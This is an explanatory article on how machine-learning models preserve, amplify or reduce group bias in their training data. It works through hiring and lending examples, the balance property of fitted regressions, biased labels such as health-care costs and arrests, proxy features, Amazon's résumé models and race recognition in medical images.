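# How machine learning models inherit, reduce or amplify bias in their training data

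## What it means for a model to be more or less biased than its data

In machine learning, engineers don't write a program's rules by hand. They give a computer many past cases and an algorithm that searches for patterns linking the facts of each case to its outcome. This produces a model that people can apply to new cases. Lenders, employers and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job or release before trial. Language models and image generators are built in a similar way from text and pictures. Many of the past cases record human choices, some of them prejudiced, and many others reflect groups' unequal chances in society. A model that learns from these cases may repeat, weaken or exaggerate their bias. Telling which it has done requires a measure of bias and something to compare the model with.

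### A hiring example

Suppose a firm holds files on 1,800 past applicants, 900 from group A and 900 from group B. Each file lists features, which are facts the model may use as inputs, such as whether the applicant has a trade certificate. Each file also has a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict, which is 1 if recruiters hired the applicant and 0 if they did not. Group membership here is a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that should not lead to anyone being treated worse. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) notes that discrimination law specifies which characteristics are protected in employment, credit and housing. For a new applicant, the model produces a prediction, usually a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the label is 1.

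The recruiters hired 270 applicants from A (30%) and 180 from B (20%). This difference of 10 percentage points is the group disparity in the labels. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) describes the four-fifths rule, a widely used legal guideline under which one group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the other's. B's rate is 67% of A's, which is below that threshold. But the law allows for justifications such as business necessity, because very different conduct can produce the same two percentages.

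Two firms each receive 900 applications from group A and 900 from group B. At the single-standard firm, 600 of the A applicants and 300 of the B applicants hold a certificate. Its recruiters hire 40% of certificate holders and 10% of everyone else, whatever their group, which makes 240 + 30 = 270 hires from A and 120 + 60 = 180 from B. At the double-standard firm, half of each group holds the certificate. Its recruiters hire 50% of A's holders and 10% of A's other applicants, but only 40% of B's holders and none of B's others, which again makes 270 hires from A and 180 from B. The double-standard firm gives an applicant from B a chance 10 percentage points lower than an applicant from A with the same certificate status, but this can't be detected from the overall hiring rates, which are the same at both firms.

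Checking how the chosen people perform later does not reliably show whether the decisions were biased either. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) gives the example of a bank that lends to every applicant with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time and borrowers from the other 64%, only because more of the first group's applicants are far above that threshold. An analyst who looked only at repayment would wrongly conclude that the bank had held the first group to a stricter standard.

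They propose looking for both signs together, with a group getting fewer loans and also repaying more often. They prove that this combination establishes a double standard, provided that the mix of the two groups shifts steadily in one direction as the chance of repayment rises. This condition held approximately in data from lending, law schools, bail and policing. When they applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California, they found evidence of discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people. Without the condition, the test can give the wrong answer. In an example they construct, everyone faces the same 50% cutoff, but one group gets fewer loans (38% against 50%) and repays more often (67% against 62%) because its applicants' chances of repayment are more spread out.

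Treating people with the same records alike can still be unfair. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) discusses *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for internal transfers. The rule treated Black and white employees with the same schooling alike, but it shut out Black employees who could do the work and lacked the diploma partly because of discrimination in schools. The paper distinguishes direct discrimination, which is differential treatment based on group itself, from systemic discrimination, which covers disparities that arise through other people's earlier or parallel decisions.

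In one experiment, hiring managers rated résumés. Some had distinctively white names, and some had distinctively Black names with comparable work histories. A third set had distinctively Black names and work histories that reflected the discrimination an earlier study had measured. This third set scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below the résumés with white names. Changing the name alone made a small, statistically insignificant difference, so most of the penalty came through the work history. An analyst who compared only applicants with matching histories would have missed that part of the penalty. Whether the single-standard firm is biased therefore depends on how people obtained the certificate and whether the job needs it.

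### Three baselines

A claim that a model is "less biased" is incomplete unless we know what the model is being compared with. The usual comparisons are with the training records, the people whose decisions produced them, and the outside world. Each comparison can give a different answer for the same model.

Suppose the firm trains a model only on files from its head office, where the gap happened to be small. It then gives the same new applicants, again 900 from each group, to the model and to its recruiters across all offices. The model selects 450 people, and the recruiters together also select 450.

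| | Rate for A | Rate for B | Gap (points) | B's share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-office records | 27% | 23% | 4 | 46% |
| Recruiters, all offices | 30% | 20% | 10 | 40% |
| Model | 28% | 22% | 6 | 44% |
| Workforce in the occupation | – | – | – | 48% |

This model can accurately be called more biased or less biased, depending on the comparison. Its gap is 6 points, wider than the 4 points in its training records but narrower than the 10 points under the firm's recruiters, so B's applicants are better off with the model. Its selections are still more skewed than the workforce, where B holds 48% of the jobs.

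The third baseline needs the most care because "the world" may mean the world as it is or as it ought to be. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, the objectionable social arrangements that even perfectly accurate data would record. The 48% in the table shows only who has the jobs now, which may reflect decades of exclusion.

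Yeom and Tschantz similarly distinguish between the trait a decision is about, the label that stands in for it, and the prediction. In their example of criminal reoffending, the trait is whether a person commits another crime, but the label records only crimes that the authorities detect, and there is evidence that police arrest Black Americans more often than white Americans for the same crime. They consider a model's disparity justified only up to the disparity in the trait. Since the trait usually can't be measured, people have to assume how much it differs between groups. Someone who believes the groups are equally able will count all 10 points of the hiring gap as excess, while someone who believes the labels are accurate will count none of it.

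The amount of bias amplification measured in a model can depend heavily on the baseline. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences. They measured how strongly occupations influenced its choice between "he" and "she", and compared the same outputs with three baselines. The amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split of pronouns, and 0.037 ± 0.031 relative to how often the words occur together in English Wikipedia, part of the model's training text. There was no amplification relative to US labour statistics.

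### Measuring amplification

In machine learning, "bias amplification" usually refers to the first baseline, the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, define it by a subtraction, in a study of software that grades school science answers:

amplification = (model's rate for A − model's rate for B) − (data's rate for A − data's rate for B)

A positive value means the model has widened the gap in the data (bias amplification), and zero means it has kept the gap the same (bias preservation). A negative value means the model has narrowed the gap (bias reduction) or reversed it. If the hiring records show hiring rates of 30% and 20% for two groups and a model selects 33% and 18%, amplification is 15 − 10 = 5 percentage points.

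The same study breaks this number down into errors, which helps show where a widened gap comes from. Suppose the model wrongly selects 5% of A's applicants, people the recruiters turned down, and wrongly rejects 2%, people they hired. A's selection rate then rises by 3 points. If the model wrongly selects 2% of B's applicants and wrongly rejects 4%, B's rate falls by 2 points. Together, these shifts account for the 5 points. If the model made each kind of error equally often in both groups, the gap would stay the same, however inaccurate the model was.

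The two gaps in the measure should come from the same people, so *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) computes both the labels' gap and the predictions' gap on one test set. The model should also select the same overall share of applicants as the recruiters did. A model that picks 15% of A and 10% of B has halved the gap in points, but B's applicants are still only two thirds as likely to be selected as A's. A strongly negative value can also hide a new problem. A model that selects 20% of A and 32% of B scores −22, but it favors B by more than the recruiters favored A.

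A model with zero amplification can still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a score meant to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and found amplification close to zero at almost every cut-off. But at all realistic cut-offs, the score marked people who did not go on to reoffend as high risk at widely different rates in the two racial groups they compared. The amplification measure uses the labels as its standard, so it cannot detect problems with them.

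*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to accuracy instead. It divides the gap in test error between two groups under one shared model by the gap that would appear if each group had its own model. A result above 1 counts as amplification. A model can amplify bias in this sense even if the hiring gap stays at exactly 10 points.

### Why a fitted model keeps the gap by default

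For the commonest statistical models, preservation is a mathematical consequence of fitting them. Let yᵢ be the label of applicant i, and let gᵢ be 1 if the applicant belongs to B and 0 otherwise. A linear regression predicts

pᵢ = a + b·gᵢ + (a weighted sum of the other features)

and least-squares fitting chooses a, b and the other weights so as to minimise the sum of (yᵢ − pᵢ)². At the minimum, the slope of that sum with respect to each weight must be zero. For the intercept a, this gives

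Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

so predictions and labels have the same total. For the group weight b, it gives

Σ gᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0

Because gᵢ is zero for everyone in A, the second sum includes only people in B. The predictions for B therefore add up to the labels for B, and the average prediction in B equals the average label, 20%. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the same is true for A, where both averages are 30%. The gap in average predictions is 10 points, the same as the gap in labels, so amplification is zero.

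Logistic regression, the standard choice for yes-or-no labels, passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to keep predictions between 0 and 1, and it minimises a different loss. The slope of that loss with respect to the weighted sum is again pᵢ − yᵢ, so both equations still hold. The argument does not depend on the other features. The group averages are 30% and 20% at both firms, although the weights differ. At the single-standard firm, least squares gives the group indicator a weight of zero, and the certificate accounts for the whole gap. At the double-standard firm, the indicator gets a weight of −0.10.

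Actuaries call the first equation the balance property, since an insurer wants its prices to add up to its claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, credits the general result to the statisticians Nelder and Wedderburn and points out that it concerns only the fitting procedure. The equations therefore hold however the data arose, whether the labels are fair or prejudiced.

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) tests this on real workers' compensation claims, which cost about 13,000 on average. A Poisson regression, which obeys the same equations, had an average error of exactly zero for women and for men on the claims used to fit it. That guarantee does not extend to held-out claims, but the errors there were small: women contributed 105 to the overall average error and men 20. Boosted trees are a more flexible method with no such guarantee. Even on the training claims,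 after a correction to their overall level, they predicted too little for women and too much for men, with each group contributing 284 to the overall average error in opposite directions. For a model that predicted the same cost for everyone, each contribution was 969, so the trees kept about 71% of the gap between the sexes.

Many models other than regressions also nearly preserve the gap in label rates between groups. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows that if a model is built only to minimise prediction error and comes near the best achievable error, its scores are nearly calibrated within each group. This means that of the people in a group who score 0.3, about 30% have the label 1. Calibrated scores average to the group's own label rate, so the gap between groups' average scores is close to the gap between their label rates.

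The theorem alone gives only a loose bound. For a group that makes up half the population, a squared error just 0.001 above the best achievable still allows a calibration error of about 0.09, which is nearly as large as the hiring gap. The accompanying experiments are more persuasive. On census data and on records of defendants in Florida, scores were fairly close to calibrated for many groupings, even when the model was not given the group attribute. The result can fail when the attribute matters for the label and the other features do not reveal it, or when the model is too simple to fit the pattern.

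### What can move the gap

If plain fitting preserves the disparity, any reduction or amplification needs a cause. Label bias, a systematic error in the labels that differs between groups, is not one in this sense: it separates the data from the world, and a well-fitted model carries it over intact. The possible causes are these:

- The model may lack information about the group. At the double-standard firm, a model with only the certificate as input predicts 45% for holders and 5% for others, which averages 25% in both groups, and the gap disappears. At the single-standard firm the same restriction changes nothing, because there the certificate is a proxy feature, an input that carries information about the protected attribute.
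- A cut-off may turn scores into decisions. If the double-standard firm hires the 450 applicants with the highest scores from the full regression, it takes every certificate holder from A and nobody from B, and a gap of 10 points becomes 50. Where human decisions were merely inconsistent, a cut-off can also shrink the gap.
- The fitting may stop short of the plain minimum or have too few examples to work with. Subramonian and colleagues find that penalties on large weights, training time and model size all affect amplification in their sense of the word. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, trace some of the excess to a common training method, gradient descent, which overrates weakly predictive features when data are scarce. In the grading study by Wang and colleagues, high-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of the data, so mistakes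 on them barely affected the fit.
- The people the model scores may differ from the people in its records, for instance because an earlier decision-maker selected who got into them.
- Developers may train the model further, or correct it on purpose.
- A model's own outputs may enter the data for the next model, so that a small shift in the gap repeats with each round.

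## Labels that record past discrimination

A well-fitted model keeps the gap in its labels, so it also keeps any error in them. This error enters before training, when someone chooses a recorded quantity to stand in for what they care about, such as medical costs for medical need, arrests for offences, or a supervisor's rating for good work.

### A label with a penalty in it

Let y* be a person's true outcome, say how well an employee works on a scale from 0 to 100, and let y be the recorded label, here the supervisor's rating. As before, g is 1 for people in group B and 0 for people in group A. Suppose supervisors take δ points off everyone in B:

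y = y* − δ·g

A model that predicts this label perfectly gives every person the prediction p = y. Its error against the true outcome is therefore

p − y* = −δ·g

which is zero for everyone in A and −δ for everyone in B. The model underrates B by the whole penalty. With δ = 5, an employee from B whose work merits 71 gets a prediction of 66, and ranks below an employee from A whose work merits 68.

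An imperfect model also reproduces the penalty on average. The balance equations for regression make the average prediction in B equal the average label in B, which is 5 points below B's average true performance. If the two groups perform equally well, the labels and predictions both show a 5-point gap, so measured amplification is zero. Leaving group membership out of the model's inputs doesn't remove the penalty. The best prediction from the other features x is then E[y*|x] − δ·P(B|x), so each person loses points in proportion to how likely someone with their features is to belong to B.

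With yes-or-no labels, the penalty appears as missed cases. If 30% of each group deserves the label 1, but the record keepers overlook one in three deserving people in B, the labels show rates of 30% and 20%. These rates match those in the hiring files, even though both groups are equally deserving.

Label bias does much more harm than carelessness because it shifts the ratings of a whole group in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. If supervisors added and subtracted points at random, whoever the employee was, the errors would cancel out over many ratings and a model could still learn the true pattern.

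### Why held-out data do not reveal the error

Engineers usually test a model on held-out data, cases they set aside before training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training cases, but it can't reveal label bias, because the same supervisors rated the employees in both sets and took off the same 5 points.

Suppose the recorded ratings understate the performance of everyone in group B by 5 points, and half the employees in the test set belong to B. A model that predicts the ratings perfectly has a test error of zero. A model that predicts true performance perfectly has a mean squared error of ½·0 + ½·5² = 12.5. Standard validation therefore selects the biased first model, and a larger test set only makes that choice look more certain. A fairness audit that relies on the recorded ratings has the same problem, because the accurate model appears to favour B by 5 points.

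### Health-care costs as a label for medical need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, measured an error of this kind in software that US health systems were using. Many of these systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer patients with complex needs extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to identify candidates. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The software in the study gives each patient a risk score, which is the predicted cost of their care in the following year. It bases the prediction on a year of the patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race.

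The researchers obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white people who were patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so the score did not track need equally well in both groups. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia among Black patients at a given score. To estimate the effect on programme places, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the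 margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software was good at predicting cost, the label it was trained on. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The problem was the use of cost as a measure of need, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This difference corresponds to δ. It falls to $1,144 if the comparison also holds the specific conditions constant.

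An auditor who looked only at the raw averages would have had little reason to suspect bias. Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) and slightly higher scores. But they also had more chronic conditions (an average of 1.9 against 1.2), and their costs were lower than that difference in health would imply.

All these patients had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers that come with poverty, such as transport and the demands of work or child care, and to patients' relationships with doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

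The researchers then trained three new models in the same way and changed only the label. The table shows who was in the top 3% of risk scores for each model.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
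| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, but made the algorithm modestly worse at finding expensive patients. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. Replacing the cost label with an index that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

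Doctors helped decide who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing the ones with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

Cost was an understandable label, because the programmes exist partly to save money and cost prediction was standard across the industry. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, since a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9). If some of their illness went undiagnosed as a result, the real gap in need was wider than the study measured.

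### Arrests as a label for offences

The risk scores that courts use predict new arrests, not new offences. The chance of an arrest is the chance of an offence multiplied by the chance that an offence leads to an arrest. If offences are more likely to lead to arrest in one group than in another, arrests are a biased label for offences.

Evidence suggests that drug arrests overstate drug offending by Black Americans. In *Racial Disparities in the Enforcement of Marijuana Violations in the US*, Butcher, Robinson and colleagues (2022) found racial gaps in arrests that the number of days people use marijuana cannot explain. The gaps shrink when the comparison uses the number of days people buy it in public, which Black respondents report doing more often. Enforcement seems to depend on what police can see, so a model trained on these arrests would learn to rate people as higher risk when their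 drug activity is more visible to police.

Researchers have often treated arrests for violent crime as a more reliable label, because police have less discretion over whether to make them. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a Black offender, so arrest labels understated Black offending relative to white offending. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62% against 44%) and robbery (36% against 19%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%). If 10% of each group committed a robbery known to police, these arrest rates would label 3.6% of the white group and 1.9% of the Black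 group as offenders, and a model trained on those labels would rate the white group as nearly twice as risky.

Much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders comes from where they live. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, police made an arrest in 26% of cases. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, they made an arrest in 54%. Black and white offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but when the two areas are pooled, the rate for Black offenders is 15 percentage points lower. A risk score trained on both areas would tend to underestimate reoffending by the kinds of defendants who are more common in Memphis.

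Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or communities with reason to distrust the police may cooperate with them less. Most violent crime in the data took place between people of the same race, so if the first explanation is right, the label understates offending by Black people because police neglect Black victims.

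These figures don't provide a single correction for bias in arrest records. After the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the link between the offender's race and arrest still varied in size, and sometimes in direction, with the victim's race and the area. The records also leave out crimes that the police never heard about. A national survey estimated that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019. A score that predicts arrest for any offence combines drug arrests with arrests for violent crimes, and the errors in the two may be in opposite directions.

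### When more information makes the predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that adding a feature to a model can make its predictions worse if the label is biased. Engineers commonly give a model every feature they have because they assume that useful information improves predictions and useless information does no harm.

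Their main example is neighbourhood, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose one offence in two leads to an arrest in a heavily policed area and one in four elsewhere, and that people in both places commit an average of 10 offences per period. Two people each had four arrests in the last period. The one in the heavily policed area committed about 8 offences, and the other about 16. If both move halfway back to the average, they will commit 9 and 13 offences in the next period, leading to 4.5 and 3.25 arrests. A model given the neighbourhood correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, although the second will commit more offences. A model given only past arrests rates the two equally, which is closer to the truth about their offences.

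The paper proves a general version of this. If, among people who are alike on all the other features, the extra feature rises with the label but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse, then leaving it out reduces the average squared error on the true outcome. The result assumes that the prediction is linear in that feature. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise unrelated to the features, the usual advice that more information helps still holds.

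Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether leaving out neighbourhood improves predictions of offending, using 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. Nobody knows which of these people went on to offend, so they simulated offending under a range of assumptions about the effect of neighbourhood. Leaving it out gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and arrest record, while including it gave better predictions if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The arrest data can't show which assumption is right.

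Researchers trained two models to predict medical costs, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to mimic their patients' records. One model had 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the other had only the 128 inputs on current health. The dataset also included patients' chronic diseases the following year, a better outcome than cost for judging the models. However many places the care programme had, choosing patients using the smaller model identified more of those who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and enrolled more Black patients. So part of the harm from a bad label can come from features that help the model predict the label's errors.

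### Supervisors' ratings as a label for performance

Employers commonly use managers' reviews as a stand-in for job performance, so the label directly records a manager's opinion. Obermeyer and colleagues list supervisory ratings among the labels that race and gender bias affect, though they don't estimate by how much. The bias is hard to measure because many jobs leave no separate record of performance to compare with the rating. Where one exists, such as a salesperson's revenue, an employer could check whether people with equal revenue get equal ratings, much as the health study compared costs among equally sick patients. But if managers give the best customers to one group, revenue will also understate how well the others perform.

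Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, describe a related case in which later outcomes reveal bias in earlier opinions. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race, and those students then get better college grades than their letters suggested. A model that predicts grades and has each applicant's race as an input can learn that the same letter predicts different grades in the two groups, and adjust for it. This works because the bias is in an input, and the label is more reliable. If the label were a biased rating, including race would instead let the model learn the penalty exactly.

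### What it would take to identify the error

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) sets out the problem as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Label bias arises along the arrow from the true outcome Y* to the recorded label Y. Other arrows run to the past decision D from the features X and from any facts that only the human decision-maker knows. The decision can change both Y* and Y. For instance, enrolling a patient in a care programme may improve their health while raising their costs. Decisions also determine whose outcomes are observed, which creates a separate problem of selection.

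On this account, developers build a model in two steps. They first use the available records to estimate Y* (measurement), then train a model to predict that estimate from X (prediction). Held-out data can test only the prediction step. Developers who train directly on the recorded label Y are still making a measurement choice, because they assume that Y = Y*. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of algorithms and found that 66 made this assumption. They recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test, which involves imagining a model that predicts the label perfectly and asking what concerns remain. For example, a model that predicted medical costs perfectly would still give equally sick patients different scores.

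The labels alone can't reveal the size of the penalty, because the data show only the sum of the penalty and the true gap. Suppose ratings average 70 in group A and 65 in group B. The groups might perform equally, with a penalty of 5 points; B might be 5 points behind, with no penalty; or B might be 3 points ahead, with a penalty of 8. All three explanations fit the ratings equally well. Kusner and Loftus (2020) argue more generally in *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* that many causal models can produce the same dataset, so choosing between them takes experiments, expert knowledge and openly stated assumptions.

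The most direct remedy is to measure the true outcome for some of the people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend this even if the sample is too small to train a model on. A few hundred people per group can be enough. Suppose an employer arranges blind assessments of 400 randomly chosen employees from each group, and the difference between assessment and rating has a standard deviation of 10 points within each group. The estimated penalty then has a standard error of √(100/400 + 100/400), or about 0.7 points, so a penalty of 5 points would be easy to detect. But the assessments must be free of the supervisors' prejudice, and the sample must be random within each group.

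If nobody can measure the true outcome, several imperfect labels may help. Developers can train a model on one label and test it against the others, as the health study did with cost and illness. Statistical methods such as latent class analysis can also estimate the error in each label from how often the labels agree. They assume that, among people with the same true outcome, errors in one label are unrelated to errors in the others. Two supervisors who share a prejudice tend to make the same errors, which violates this assumption and makes their ratings look more accurate than they are.

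For crime, Fogliato and colleagues suggest combining police records with victim surveys and people's own reports of their offending, though each source has gaps. Self-report studies have mostly followed young people in particular places, such as Philadelphia and Maricopa County, Arizona, so their findings may not apply to older defendants elsewhere.

When none of this is available, an analyst can calculate how large the error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If A's average rating is 70 and B's is 65, the claim that B performs worse holds only if supervisors underrate B by less than 5 points. Judging whether a 5-point penalty is plausible requires knowing how supervisors in that workplace behave, which more ratings from the same supervisors won't reveal.

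## Features that stand in for a protected attribute

An employer who suspects that supervisors underrate group B could delete group membership from the model's inputs, but this would remove only part of the penalty in the labels, because the remaining features carry information about who belongs to which group. Designers of criminal justice software already leave out race. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, found that none of the prediction tools that US police, courts and parole boards most often use takes race as an input.

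### How much of a penalty survives deletion

Suppose again that supervisors take δ points off everyone in B. Without group membership as an input, a well-fitted model takes δ·q points off each person, where q is the share of people with the same features x who belong to B. The resulting gap between the groups is δ times the difference between the average q in B and the average q in A.

Let π be B's share of the population, and let g again be 1 for people in B and 0 for people in A. Among people with the same x, a fraction q belong to B, so the average of g·q over everyone equals the average of q². This gives

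average q in B = E[q²] / π

average q in A = (π − E[q²]) / (1 − π)

and the difference between them is

(E[q²] − π²) / (π(1 − π)) = Var(q) / Var(g) = R²

R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. It is 0 if they carry no information about group and 1 if they identify everyone's group exactly. After the protected attribute is deleted, a gap of δ·R² remains, where δ is the penalty. If the penalty is 10 points, features with an R² of 0.3 leave a gap of 3 points, and features with an R² of 0.8 leave a gap of 8.

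A single weak clue to group preserves very little of the penalty, but many together can preserve most of it. Suppose 60% of B and 40% of A mention a certain hobby on their résumés. That feature alone has an R² of 0.04, so it preserves 0.4 of the 10 points. If a linear model has ten such features, unrelated to one another within each group, R² rises to 0.29. With a hundred it reaches 0.81, although no single feature would look to an auditor like a stand-in for group.

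Deleting the protected attribute also shifts some of the penalty onto people in A. Suppose 80% of residents in one postcode belong to B, and 80% in another, equally large postcode belong to A. If postcode is the only clue to group, everyone in the first loses 8 points and everyone in the second loses 2. The average loss is 6.8 points in B and 3.2 in A, which leaves a gap of 3.6 points. Members of A who live in the first postcode now lose 8 points, even though supervisors never marked them down.

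Economists call this effect omitted-variable bias. Yang and Dobbie illustrate it with a hypothetical group of 50 Black and 50 white defendants, in which 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record. In a regression that includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the estimated chance of missing a court date, and being Black adds 33.0. Without race, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points because a record now partly stands in for race. Records are 50 percentage points more common among the Black defendants, so the extra 16.6 points of weight raise their average score by about 8 points relative to white defendants. This is a quarter of the 33 points estimated for race in the first regression, because a record explains about a quarter of the variation in race.

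The formula assumes that the penalty is the same size for everyone in B, that the model comes close to the best prediction its features allow, and that the people it scores resemble those in its training data. It also covers only the penalty, which may not be the whole gap. At the single-standard firm, there was no penalty, yet the whole gap remained after the protected attribute was deleted. If discrimination has also damaged the features, for example by keeping people in B out of the courses that lead to a certificate, that harm adds to δ·R².

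### What a cut-off does to the surviving gap

R² gives the fraction of the penalty that remains in average scores. The fraction that remains in yes-or-no decisions based on those scores can be very different, because it depends on how many people score close to the cut-off.

In the postcode example, suppose everyone's work merits a score of 70. The model gives 62 to people in the first postcode and 68 to people in the second. An employer who promotes the top half promotes everyone from the second postcode and nobody from the first, so 80% of A and 20% of B are promoted. The 3.6-point gap in average scores becomes a 60-percentage-point gap in promotion rates. If the employer instead promotes everyone who scores above 60, there is no gap in promotion rates because everyone is promoted.

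In practice, merit varies from person to person, which reduces the effect. Suppose merit follows the same bell curve in both postcodes, and the model can predict it accurately from features unrelated to group. Promoting the top half then produces a gap of about 7 percentage points if merit has a standard deviation of 20 points, and about 27 percentage points if the standard deviation is 5.

### Amazon's résumé models

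The best-known case of this problem in hiring comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. From 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, that learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past applicants' résumés. The software rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the software's ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

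Amazon's models gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", for example in the name of a chess club, and to graduates of two women-only colleges. Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to these terms, but according to Dastin's sources, they might still find other ways to sort candidates that could prove discriminatory. The models also favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

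Such edits achieve little because the many weak clues left in the data add up. In the example with a hundred features, removing two lowers the remaining gap from 8.06 points to 8.03. Removing "women's" should help more, because it is a much stronger clue than any of those hundred, but a model with thousands of other terms can recover much of the same information.

Dastin attributes the bias to the training data, since most of the résumés came from men. The shortage of women could have been enough if the models scored applicants by how closely they resembled past ones. It can't be the whole explanation if the models learned to predict recruiters' decisions, because the word "women's" would have had little value as a predictor if recruiters had held women and men to the same standard, however few résumés contained it. Dastin does not report which label the team used.

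The story does not report a measured gap either. It describes a tool that worked badly in general, often recommending unqualified people and producing results that were close to random. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Race in medical images

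A proxy in a medical image, unlike a word in a résumé, can be invisible to the people who check the data. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans alone. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random patient from a racial group as more likely to belong to it than a random patient from outside it. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

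The researchers looked for an obvious clue that would explain how the models identified race, but found none. Body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density and the pattern of diseases each reached 0.61. The models could still identify race after the researchers filtered out much of the detail in the images, so an engineer who wanted to delete race from these data would not know what to remove.

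A model that could identify race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* defines a proxy as a component of a model that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and has a causal influence on the model's output. Causal influence is hard to check. A common test is whether a new classifier can recover race from a diagnostic model's internal features, but Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) found in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that passing this test does not establish that the model uses race for its diagnoses. They also found that part of the difference in error rates between groups went away when they matched the groups in the test data more closely, for example in how common each disease was.

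*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many diagnostic models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans. Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. This is a correlation across models, but training methods that suppress demographic information also reduced the differences on data from the same source as the training data, which supports a causal reading. The improvement did not reliably carry over to data from other hospitals, where the fairest models were often those that encoded the least demographic information.

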